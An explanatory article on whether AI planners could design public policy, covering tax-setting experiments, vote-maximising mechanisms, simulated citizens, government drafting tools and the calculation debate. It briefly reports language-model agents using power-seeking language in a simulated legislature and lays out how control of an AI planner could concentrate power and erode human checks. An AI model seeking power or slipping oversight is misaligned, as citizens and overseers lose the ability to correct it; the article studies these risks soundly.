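# AI-designed policy and the concentration of power: can superhuman planners govern well, and who would control them?

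## What does it mean for an AI system to design policy?

Public policy is what a government does, or decides not to do, about a public matter, including the laws it passes, the taxes and charges it sets, and the services it runs. An AI planner is an AI system that proposes or chooses public policies by working out how well they would serve a stated goal. Some writers on advanced AI expect such systems to outdo the ministries, central banks and commissions that do this work now. One of them is Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he thinks it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could bring poor countries growth at least as fast as the roughly 10% a year that several East Asian economies achieved in the late twentieth century.

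A superhuman planner is a hypothetical AI system that predicts and designs policy better than any human expert or institution. This is narrower than machine superintelligence, which *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) defines as a general artificial intelligence that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities. A system could be superhuman at tax design and useless at chemistry. *Max* (Parson, 2020), a thought experiment about an AI that runs a whole economy, likewise assumes only unlimited computing power for the task, not general superintelligence, and supposes that humans still control the system.

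The main objection to having an AI system design policy for everyone is that it looks like central planning, which people objected to before computers existed. Under central planning, one authority decides for many people what they could otherwise decide separately or by trading with each other. Whoever controls the AI system would hold that authority. How far the objection applies depends on which parts of policy-making the system takes over.

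### The steps of making policy

In 1956 the American political scientist Harold Lasswell divided the policy process into seven functions. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) lists them as intelligence (somebody collects information), recommendation (somebody proposes a course), prescription (an authority turns it into a rule), invocation and application (officials apply the rule to particular cases), appraisal (somebody judges how it went) and termination (the authority drops the rule). The list has no separate step for choosing the goal. That choice matters a great deal with AI planners, so a more useful division is choosing the objective, gathering facts, predicting effects, drafting options, deciding, enforcing and revising.

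Real governments seldom go through these steps in order. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials mostly "muddle through", changing existing policy a little at a time and often discovering what they want while they argue about how to get it. The steps are still worth separating, because a government can hand one to an AI system and keep the others.

Suppose a city council is considering charging cars to enter the congested centre. Congestion is a coordination problem, meaning that people who each choose alone all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Everyone would get to work sooner if a fifth of the drivers took the bus, but no driver gains by being the one who switches. The council first counts cars and surveys who drives and why. It then has to predict how many people would stop driving at a given price, draft a rule that fixes the zone, hours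 and exemptions, and vote on it. If the charge passes, the council enforces it with cameras and fines, and reviews it after a year or so.

All of this presupposes an objective, meaning the goal, with its weights between people and aims, that someone tells the planner to pursue. Suppose everyone accepts the forecasts. A charge of £4 saves 10,000 hours of travel a day and takes £20,000 a day from drivers on low incomes; a charge of £8 saves 13,000 hours and takes £35,000 from them. Let the objective value an hour at £10 and subtract what low-income drivers pay, multiplied by a weight *w*. The scores are then:

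- £4 charge: 100,000 − 20,000*w*
- £8 charge: 130,000 − 35,000*w*

The two charges score equally when *w* is 2. If the council counts a pound lost by a poor driver as worth less than two pounds of saved time, the higher charge scores better, and if it counts that pound for more, the lower one does. A better traffic model would make the forecasts more accurate but would not change *w*. A planner could survey residents and work out a value from their answers, but someone would still have to decide whose answers count and how to combine them. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is no established science for deciding what goal to optimise for. It also raises a more radical doubt, that a single scale of better and worse may be too crude for a society.

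### Degrees of delegation

Engineers have long used scales to rate how much of a task a machine does without a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank developed for operating undersea equipment remotely. For today's AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses five levels, named after the human user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. Policy needs a slightly different scale because the "user" is a public body and it hands over decision rights, the recognised power to make a given choice and have it carried out. Five degrees are enough: adviser, drafter, designer whose plan humans ratify, decider, and decider that also enforces.

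An AI adviser answers questions. For example, council officers might ask what a £4 charge would do to traffic on the ring road and receive a forecast. The council delegates only the task of estimating the effects, but this can still affect the debate. If the forecast covers travel times and omits the takings of corner shops, councillors may never discuss the shops. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) supports roughly this role for AI. It accepts that algorithms can help to evaluate policies and reveal what people prefer, but holds that they should assist political decision-makers and never replace them.

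An AI drafter writes the schemes. It gives the council three, each with a zone, a price and a list of exemptions, and the council picks one, so the AI now chooses the options. A councillor who wants something else can still propose it, but she has to work out the details herself and defend her scheme against three that come with full forecasts.

When an AI system designs the policy, the council states its objective and limits (such as no charge at night or for ambulances) and gets back one complete plan, perhaps with a different price for every street and quarter of an hour, which it can only accept or reject. The council no longer makes the trade-offs within the plan, because changing one exemption may upset prices all over the city in ways that nobody on the council can work out. It keeps the formal right to decide, but that right may give it little real control. *Levels of Autonomy for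 AI Agents* lists keeping users engaged and their approvals meaningful among the open problems of its approver level.

A decider sets the charge drivers pay and changes it when traffic changes, without a council vote. The council still sets the objective and can withdraw the system's mandate, but it can respond to a charge only after it has taken effect.

At the top of the scale, the planner also runs the cameras, sends the fines and rules on appeals. The last thing people lose is discretion over single cases, such as a clerk's power to cancel a fine because the driver was taking a neighbour to hospital. The council's position now resembles that of the observer in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise take part. The paper also leaves open what happens after someone presses the switch. This would be a practical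 problem for the city, because by then the bus timetable may depend on the charge and the staff who used to run traffic policy may have left.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares AI systems used to govern AI with administrative agencies, which are more expert than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and which may drift from their original goals. Administrative law already has rules for this, covering when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate, and which procedures the agency must follow. The comparison shows that expertise alone does not rule out control, but it leaves open whether the same rules would work for a system whose decisions its overseers may be unable to understand, a difficulty Caputo himself raises. He also warns that delegation may damage legitimacy, meaning the right to rule as distinct from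 the ability to rule well.

### Planning an economy and designing rules

The scale measures how much of one decision a planner takes over, but not how many decisions it takes over. Parson observes that AI systems have so far mostly advised, assisted or replaced actors in decisions those actors already make, whereas later systems could control outcomes that no single actor decides today. The largest of these outcomes is which goods firms across the economy produce, in what amounts and at what prices.

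An authority that fixes those things is a central planner in the strict sense. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether any authority could do this well. Ludwig von Mises argued that planners would lack the information that only market prices carry. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error, raising them for goods in shortage and lowering them for goods in surplus. Friedrich Hayek answered Lange that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people and cannot all be given to one mind. This argument is now known as the knowledge problem, and Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* extends it to AI.

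Parson describes three ways his imaginary planner could run an economy. It could tell each factory what to make and how much. It could set all prices and let firms and households respond. Or it could leave prices to the market and add a tax or subsidy to each purchase, equal to the harm or benefit to third parties (a Pigovian tax). Parson thinks production orders would fail even with unlimited computing power, because the people who carry them out have their own interests and reasons to misreport. He finds the third option the most promising because people still make their own choices.

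The road charge belongs to that third family. If one more car at eight in the morning delays the other drivers by a total of half an hour, and an hour is worth £10, the charge is £5. The council doesn't need to know who is driving or why. A plumber with a van full of tools can pay and drive in, an office worker with a flexible morning can wait until ten, and neither has to ask permission. An auction of entry permits would work in a similar way. Both are mechanisms, sets of rules that turn what people report or do into a collective outcome. Designing a mechanism is not central planning in the strict sense, because the designer sets the terms on which people choose, but people's own choices determine who does what.

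The difference between setting rules and central planning can become small. Suppose the planner sets a separate price for each driver and each trip, predicts the response, and adjusts the price until the driver does what the plan requires. The driver still formally has a choice, but the planner has picked the outcome and found the price that produces it, which comes close to giving an order. Applying rules to more areas of life has a similar effect, because a person has many ways to avoid a charge on one road but few ways to avoid a system of adjusted prices on housing, food, transport and wages. Rules therefore become more like central planning as they get more fine-grained, cover more activities, adjust faster to what each person does, and become harder to opt out of.

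One can therefore favour AI-designed policy while opposing a planned economy. Amodei is somewhat sceptical that an AI could solve the problem Mises and Hayek posed, and thinks that even if one could, governments will not and should not hand their economic policy over to it. The successful planners he has in mind pulled "a few key levers", such as support for export industries, and did not direct whole economies.

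### From better policy to concentrated power

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people can decide for others, and those others are less able to refuse, remove or correct them. Ordinary policy can cause this even without a planned economy. The worry that it will rests on a five-step argument, and each step depends on certain assumptions.

1. *A superhuman planner makes better policy.* It would have to foresee effects that officials, markets and the people concerned do not. Bad forecasts and poor design would have to be a large part of what is wrong with policy now. And there would have to be some standard of "better" that people on different sides accept.
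2. *So decisions are handed to it.* A government can take good advice and still decide for itself, so something must push it further up the scale. The push could come from problems that move faster than a council can meet, from rivalry with other governments, or from officials who dare not overrule a system with a better record than their own.
3. *Someone controls its objective, data and operation.* Some person or body must be able to set the weights, choose what the system measures, and run, alter or stop it. These powers must also lie in few hands. If a parliament set the objective, a statistics office held the data and several firms ran competing planners, no one would control the whole.
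4. *Others lose the means to check them.* Courts, voters, legislatures and the press would have to become less able to spot a bad decision or reverse it. Rulers have also needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite.
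5. *So power concentrates.* The loss of checks would have to last, and AI systems in the hands of citizens, opposition parties or smaller states would have to fail to make up for it. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim that concentration is likely, only that an extreme form of it is more likely during a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times.

The danger exists even if the planner is less capable than the argument supposes. A government may hand its decisions to a system that only seems better than its officials, and the people would then lose their checks on the government without getting better policy.

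How believable the opening claim is depends on which of three rival pictures of policy one accepts. In the first, policy is problem-solving, a search for the best means to a given goal. Fourie calls this technical rationality and links it to Lasswell. In the second, policy is expert rule, or technocracy, in which experts make the decisions because of their expertise. A close relative is epistocracy, government by those judged most likely to decide correctly. In the third, policy is negotiated power, so the road charge is whatever the shopkeepers, the bus drivers' union and the suburban commuters can each be brought to accept.

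## How far have researchers and governments gone in letting AI design policy?

Researchers have let AI systems set taxes and share out money without a human approving each decision, but only in simulated economies and small games. In these experiments, they treated policy purely as problem-solving. Governments have mostly used AI to sort documents, write drafts and flag old rules for repeal.

### Learning a tax schedule

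Income tax suits such experiments because economists already have a formula to beat. High rates raise money to redistribute, but they also give people less reason to work. In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez published a formula for the best marginal rate (the tax on the next pound earned) at an income *z*:

rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

Here *G* is the value society puts on an extra pound for people who earn more than *z*, compared with the average person. The number *a* is larger where few people earn far more than *z*, and *e* is the elasticity, how strongly people's income responds to the tax. If *G* is 0.2 and *a* is 1.5, the best rate is 68% when *e* is 0.25 and 52% when *e* is 0.5. The formula assumes that one person's response to the tax does not change anyone else's income.

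Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), working mainly at the software company Salesforce, dropped that assumption in *The AI Economist*. They built a small simulated world in which four or ten software agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Some agents earn more per house than others. Each simulation covers ten tax years, and at the start of each year an AI planner sets the tax rate for every income bracket. The agents receive equal shares of the revenue.

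Both the agents and the planner learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Each agent learns to earn coins after tax without too much effort, while the planner learns which tax rates lead to the best overall result once the agents have responded. Training is hard because every change in the rates changes what the agents should do, and the planner cannot measure a tax's effect while they are still adjusting to it. The researchers therefore had the agents practise under highly random taxes before the planner began to optimise the rates.

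One of the planner's two goals was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total income of the economy, and equality runs from 0, when one agent has everything, to 1, when all have the same amount. An economy with a total income of 1,000 coins and an equality of 0.5 scores 500. A tax that cuts income to 900 coins but raises equality to 0.6 scores 540, so the planner would choose it. Multiplying the two numbers sets an exchange rate between them, much as the weight *w* did for the road charge. A loss of about 1% in income is worth accepting for a gain of about 1% in equality.

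Zheng and colleagues first checked the method in a simple economy where Saez's assumptions hold, and the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as Saez's formula. In the more complex simulated economy with four agents, it beat the Saez taxes by over 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gain was 8.6%. On the other goal, an average of the agents' wellbeing that gives more weight to those on low incomes, the gains were 8% with four agents and 2% with ten. An earlier paper on the same system, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16% gain over Saez. The advantage depends on the goal and the simulated economy, and it was smaller with ten agents than with four, so it is hard to guess what would happen with millions.

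The planner won because the agents affected each other. When it raised a tax that only the best builder paid, the builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the poorest agents lost income. A standard estimate from the simulated data gave an elasticity of 0.87, but the Saez formula worked best with about 3. The researchers used that value in the comparison, so bad inputs to the formula don't explain the planner's win.

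In the four-agent world, the planner's winning tax schedule set its highest rates on middle incomes and its lowest on the brackets just above and below. Zheng and colleagues wrote that the environments were too complex for an intuitive explanation of such schedules, so a finance minister could say little in their defense except that they had scored well in simulation. The researchers also wrote that their results were not ready for real-world policy.

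### A rule that people voted for

The agents in that world were programs, and the researchers chose what counted as a good outcome. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used real people instead and trained their system to win votes, in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022).

Four people played an investment game for money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three all received the same amount, which was 10 or fewer. Each player decided how many of their coins to put in a common fund, which grew by 60%. A redistribution rule then divided the fund among the players. If the rule split it equally, a player got back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin they put in, so everyone was tempted to let the others contribute.

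The researchers recorded people's play and votes, then trained neural networks to imitate both. An AI system then searched for the redistribution rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. New human players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule for ten rounds each, then voted on which to use in a final paid game. The three experiments involved 4,776 people from Britain and the United States, and about 4,000 more supplied training data.

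| Rival rule | How it pays | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares for all | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | Each player gets back what they put in, plus 60% | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins that players give | 54.5% |
| AI trained on perfectly rational players | Mostly to the poorer players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | As each referee chooses | 63.3% |

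The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one in that someone who gave 2 of their 4 coins did about as well as someone who gave 5 of 10. But it paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of what they had, which punished free riders. It was simple enough to draw as a chart, unlike the AI Economist's taxes. When the starting coins were most unequal, the AI's rule lost its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule, with 47.4% of the vote, which was not reliably different from half.

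The rule trained on rational players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who could outvote the richest one. The richest player then stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. A planner trained on simulated people who behave unrealistically can therefore design a bad policy even when its search works well. The human referees were a weaker rival than the table suggests, since the researchers trained them for only about an hour. Koster and colleagues also warn that a system that maximises votes may favour majorities over minorities, and they reject the idea that their work supports "AI government".

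### Language models as planners

Since then, researchers have turned to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model can play the planner, the citizens or both, and users can describe a person or policy to it in ordinary words.

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated a tax system with 100 workers whose incomes and backgrounds were based on US census data. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who felt that higher taxes punish success. Each worker chose how many hours to work, and a planner read summaries of incomes and past results before changing the tax brackets. On the researchers' measure of social welfare, the planner's taxes scored 93% higher than the actual US federal schedule.

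The paper's abstract also claims an improvement over Saez taxes, but the Saez schedules did better in both of its tests. In the test with the seven US brackets, the tuned Saez schedule beat the federal one by 114%. The researchers found that schedule by searching around the language model's own answer, so the answer was at least a good starting point. They used a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner outperformed Saez taxation in a different simulation. Such rankings depend heavily on how each team builds its simulated economy, and neither result is much evidence about which taxes a real country should choose.

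*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tied its simulation more closely to real data. The researchers trained simulated households on survey records and fitted the rest of the model to national statistics. Its one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of the observed levels of output, consumption and productive capital, although they were less accurate for sudden turns such as the 2020 pandemic. The researchers then let a language model try out tax policies in this economy before choosing one. This raised 2025 GDP, though only in the simulation, by 8.89% compared with letting the language model choose directly, and by 10.29% when a pandemic-like shock hit the economy.

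Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) worry that a language model can give economic advice that sounds reasonable but does not fit how an economy behaves. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, they therefore place a language model inside six macroeconomic models of a type that central banks use, and reward it for the simulated effects of its choices.

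Other researchers simulate the politics as well. In Karten and colleagues' smallest simulated society, two of three workers kept voting each other in as planner, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) had 17 language-model agents debate and pass laws through crises. A charter of principles and an AI mediator cut the agents' score for power-seeking language from 1.85 to 0.45. The researchers ran few simulations and did not compare the agents with human legislators, so the results only show how language models behave when playing politicians.

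*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used simulated agents, 15 of which judged the agents only by whether their behaviour looked plausible. The paper's own test compares predictions about AI policies with what happened. In predicting whether a measure passed, a language model that read the bill and the events before it scored 0.89, where 1 is perfect, while a guess based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86.

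Le and colleagues also tested how well language models predict which groups a policy would help or harm. A single model that considered all the groups together scored 0.77. Simulating each group separately scored 0.65, which rose to 0.70 after the simulated groups exchanged three rounds of messages. Separate simulation was therefore less accurate in this test, though it may show how alliances form. Training a small model on past cases improved its predictions, which suggests that records of what groups have done help more than invented personalities.

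### Do simulated citizens match real ones?

If simulated citizens answered as real people do, a government could test a policy on them before trying it on real people. The most cited evidence that they do comes from a team led by Joon Sung Park, which interviewed 1,052 Americans and built a simulation of each from the transcript. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a fairer standard than a perfect match because people are not fully consistent.

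*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the team's interview-based copies scored 0.83 on the survey, not far above the 0.74 for copies that knew only facts such as age and sex. On economic games, the interview-based copies scored 0.66. Many policies depend on what people do with their money, so this weaker result may matter more to a planner than the survey score.

A broader test gave worse results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built simulated copies of people who had each answered over 500 questions. They then put new questions to both the people and their copies, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. Their accuracy measure subtracts the average gap between the two answers, as a share of the answer scale, from 1:

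| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| (random answers, no model) | 0.629 |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to the demographic facts. Across people, the correlation between human and simulated answers averaged only 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Peng and colleagues calculated that the copies estimated the average opinion about as well as a survey of ten people would. The copies also varied less than the people did and behaved too rationally, the same kind of error that spoiled the rational-player rule in the DeepMind game.

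Newer models still have this problem. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a long-running Dutch survey. In the test with the richest data, the best version matched a person's exact answer about 54% of the time, against 48% for a model that knew nothing about the person. The simulations reproduced the group's spread of answers better than they reproduced individual answers. They did worst on questions where people disagree widely and on people who give unusual answers.

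This limits what a planner can learn from simulated citizens. A city could use them to find confusing questions in a survey about its road charge, and perhaps to roughly gauge overall support. They would be least reliable for people whose situations differ from the typical driver's, such as a plumber or night nurse, who are often the ones a new policy harms by accident. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that governments should not base consequential decisions on such simulations without clear limits. Among other things, it would forbid simulating a population without its participation.

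### What governments have done

Governments have taken up AI for narrower tasks that come before or around a policy decision, and the law firm Fasken lists several in an overview on the legal news site Mondaq. The British government used an in-house tool to sort more than 50,000 consultation responses on water reform into themes, which took about two hours. The Italian Senate used AI to group similar amendments and spot possible filibusters, and New Zealand's drafting office tested it on explanatory notes. These systems are used in an advisory role, but a tool that sorts responses into themes also affects which complaints a minister notices.

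The Canadian province of Alberta went further by using AI in the initial drafting of a bill, reportedly a first in Canada. The Alberta Whisky Act sets rules for what distillers may sell as "Alberta Whisky". Officials and government lawyers reviewed and revised the text and kept every level of approval. The minister responsible, Dale Nally, called it a suitable test case because no lives depended on it. According to Mondaq, he found AI useful for analysing data and building the foundations of the bill.

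In the US Congress, AI drafting has spread with less planning. *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) relays an August 2026 Politico report that congressional staff and outside groups write bills with Claude and ChatGPT. The bills then go to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn proposals into sound legal text. A person who has advised the office on the technology told Politico that its lawyers spend more time fixing AI drafts than writing the bills themselves would take. That comparison comes from one anonymous adviser and was not measured, though Politico spoke to eight current and former officials in all.

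The office was already busy, preparing 30,494 bills in the 2023–24 Congress, nearly three times as many as members introduced. That would come to about 390 bills for each of the 78 attorneys it had in 2025. The attorneys' average experience has also fallen by 22% since the 2019–20 Congress. A chatbot makes drafts easier to produce, but someone still has to check how each clause fits existing law, and it is harder to increase the number of people who can do that.

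The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious drafting programme of these governments. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, and officials forecast that AI could make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The planned system would link laws with court rulings and data on how they have worked, so that it could draft laws, predict their effects and suggest amendments. Mondaq describes the programme as support for the people who write and carry out regulations.

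US federal agencies have used AI to remove rules as well as write them. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had built a tool to find regulations that no statute requires. DOGE hoped to eliminate half of all federal regulations. According to documents the newspaper obtained, the housing department had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft new regulations with Google's Gemini model.

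Albania has made an AI system a minister, but even the role promised for it is a long way from designing policy. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, the virtual assistant on the government's online services site, as a minister of state for artificial intelligence. He promised that it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts and make them free of corruption. The duties Mondaq lists are more modest: improving access to online services and helping to digitise state documents. Even if Diella chose the winners of public contracts, it would be applying purchasing rules that people had written.

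### Who set the goal, and who decided?

People chose the goal in every case, including the two experiments in which an AI system went on to make the decisions.

| Case | Who set the goal | Role of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | Researchers | Decider, for software agents |
| Democratic AI | Researchers, who chose to maximise votes | Decider, for paid players in a game |
| Alberta | Provincial government | Drafter |
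| US House | Members, their staff and outside groups | Drafter |
| UAE | Cabinet | Adviser and drafter, as planned |
| US agencies | Trump administration | Adviser on repeal, and drafter |
| Albania | Prime minister | Service assistant, with a promised role in contracts |

Democratic AI came closest to deciding policy for real people. Its rule determined what players earned, and nobody could overrule it during a round. But players could earn at most £8, the game lasted about half an hour, and the players could vote the rule out. There is no good evidence in any of the government cases that an AI system has chosen a public policy and put it into effect without human approval. None of the systems, in the laboratory or in government, was shown to be able to design real policy better than human experts, so superhuman planners remain hypothetical.

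Human approval can still provide little oversight. If housing officials checked all 1,083 sections that the DOGE tool examined, they had to review more than a hundred each working day. At that speed, a reviewer can reject obvious mistakes but has little time to find out why a rule exists or who depends on it.

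## Can a superhuman planner know enough to plan?

In the tax simulations, the AI planner could get the information it needed about the workers directly from the program. A planner for a real economy would first have to find out what people own, what they can do and what they want, and some economists think no planner ever could. They made this argument against socialist governments long before anyone proposed an AI planner.

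### The calculation debate

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, conceded that socialist planners might know exactly which goods people need most, and that people could trade their rations with each other. If smokers swap one cigar for five cigarettes, the planners can see what each is worth. His objection was about capital goods such as coal, steel and locomotives, which firms use to make other things. If the state owns all of them, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices.

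Mises's example was a new railway. Suppose one route needs 1,000 extra tonnes of steel and another needs 50,000 extra hours of work. Engineers can measure both amounts exactly and still not know which route is cheaper, because that depends on what else the steel and the workers could have produced. In a market economy, other firms bid for the same steel and workers, so prices and wages reflect those other uses.

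Counting everything in hours of labour would not help. Mises gave the example of two products that each take ten hours in all, though one uses twice as much of a raw material as the other. Counted in hours, they would be valued equally even if the material were scarce. He also denied that state enterprises could create prices by trading among themselves, since real prices require the coal producer and the iron producer to each own what they trade. He accepted that planners could manage without economic calculation in an economy where nothing ever changed.

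Lange tried to supply the missing prices in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). Consumers would buy what they liked, while a planning board announced prices for coal, steel and other inputs. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay, state managers were to produce at the lowest cost and expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would then correct its prices by trial and error. Hayek objected in 1940 that the state would need a large bureaucracy to check whether managers had found the cheapest method.

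Lange returned to the question in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). He now thought a computer could solve the equations for all the prices "in less than a second", and he called the market a computing device from before the electronic age. But he admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to check computed forecasts for consumer goods against what people bought. He wanted computers above all for planning long-term investment, where he thought current prices were a poor guide.

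Lange's equations need data, and Hayek (1945) had already argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody ever has the data for a whole society. He granted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Such facts change daily, and often only one person can use them.

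Prices let people act on such facts without sharing them. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else, even though few of them know about the mine.

Four obstacles could keep a planner from knowing enough to plan. It might be unable to calculate the plan in time, or to collect the facts the plan requires. Some of the knowledge it needs might be tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. Some facts might not exist until somebody tries something at their own risk. Greater intelligence helps much more with some of these obstacles than with others.

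### Computation

The mathematics for planning an economy came from the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, a pioneer of linear programming. For example, a textile mill might have 100 hours of loom time and need two hours to make a sheet or one to make a towel. Once the planner decides how much a sheet is worth relative to a towel, linear programming finds the best mix the looms can produce. *Programming the USSR* recounts that Kantorovich imagined applying this method to the whole Soviet economy.

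The statistician Cosma Shalizi worked out how long that might take in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). For the fastest methods he knew of, the guaranteed number of steps grows in proportion to

(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*)

Here *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* is the number of limits on them (such as hours of loom time), and *ε* is the error the planner will accept. If *m* grows with *n*, the time grows roughly as *n* to the power 3.5. A problem with 1,000 times as many quantities therefore takes about 30 billion times as long.

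In 1983 the Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products, counting each type of ball bearing separately. Good commercial software could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in two places as two goods.

| Places in the plan | Quantities to choose | Time for one plan | Doublings of computer speed needed to get back to one second |
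|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 million | 1 second | 0 |
| 1,000 | 12 billion | about 1,000 years | 35 |
| 1 million | 12 trillion | about 30 trillion years | 70 |

Hardware 1,000 times faster would cut the thousand-year plan to one year. But within any fixed time, it could handle only about seven times as many quantities, because the work grows much faster than the number of quantities. Accepting a rougher plan would save very little time, since computing time depends on the allowed error only through a logarithm. Having the computer find the right prices and letting firms choose the quantities doesn't help either, because as far as anyone knows, computing the prices is as hard as computing the plan.

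Still, the estimate does not prove that planning is impossible. The formula gives an upper limit for any linear programming problem of that size, and a real economy might have structure that makes its plan easier to find. Methods also improve. The mathematician Martin Grötschel observed that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, because of both better algorithms and faster machines. An AI system that is good at mathematics might find further shortcuts, though these may not exist.

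The planner could also divide the economy into parts and plan each one on a separate computer. That would save an enormous amount of time, but the parts share workers and materials, and each plan would ignore its effects on the others. Shalizi points out that each computer would behave much like a firm. If the computers traded with each other to fix the mismatches between their plans, the result would be something like a market.

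Faster computers would leave other difficulties in place. Linear programming assumes that half the output needs half the inputs. But a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway however few people are on board, and there is no general fast method for solving problems with such fixed costs. Fixed costs also undermine the theory that markets are efficient, so they don't favor either planning or markets.

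The planner also needs a weight for every good in every place, and no computer can calculate these weights from the production data. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but somebody would then have to fill in millions of details, many of which involve choosing whose needs matter more. An AI planner could infer some of the weights from what people buy, but it would then depend on a market in consumer goods, as Lange's board did.

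Defenders and critics of computer planning both look back to two early projects. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network to run the Soviet economy, and the CIA set up a taskforce to follow the work. According to the Cosmos Institute, a think tank for technologists, the budget was over a trillion dollars in today's money, and the Soviet leadership refused to pay. Chile's socialist government began Project Cybersyn in 1971, using telex machines to help manage the economy, and the military coup of 1973 ended it. Neither project is much evidence about whether computers can plan an economy, because the Soviet Union never built its network and Chile used its limited system only briefly.

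### Collecting the facts

Soviet planners had trouble with data long before they ran out of computing power. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) quotes a researcher from a 1973 book on Soviet planning who complained that cleaning data took 90% of his time. Hayek thought the problem went deeper, because officials compiling statistics have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. For example, a table that lists 400 lathes will not show that one is idle this week because its operator is ill.

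This part of Hayek's case is weaker than it was in 1945. A modern AI system can read repair logs, emails and delivery notes, look at camera images, and follow sensors on the lathe, so it doesn't need its facts in a table. For similar reasons, Acemoglu (2023) suggests in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* that AI may have fundamentally changed Hayek's argument. The legal scholar Feng Xiang is more confident and calls AI a real alternative to market signals.

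A more intelligent planner can make better use of the records it has. For example, it can infer from late deliveries that a machine has broken down. But it cannot recover a fact that left no trace, and it has no special power to make people share what they would rather keep private. Getting those facts takes sensors and access, which a government might obtain by law or by surveillance. People may also lie to the planner when its decision affects them.

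Robson and Tosi argue in *AI and Political Economy* that a planner could never have the facts it needs, because it would have to follow the thoughts of everyone in the world economy as they change. This sets the standard too high. Markets work without anyone following all those thoughts, and a planner that predicted demand for bread to within 2% would not need to know why each person wanted a loaf.

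They have a better argument about other AI systems. If firms and households also use AI to decide what to buy and sell, the planner has to predict those systems, including how they will respond to the planner. Progress in AI makes the planner more capable but may also make the economy harder to predict. Comparing a 2026 planner with the economy of 1945 leaves this out. The difficulty would be smaller if only the planner had the best systems, but that would require keeping them from everyone else.

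### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". Someone who rides a bicycle well usually can't explain how they stay upright. If an economy depends on such skills, a planner can't learn them by surveying people.

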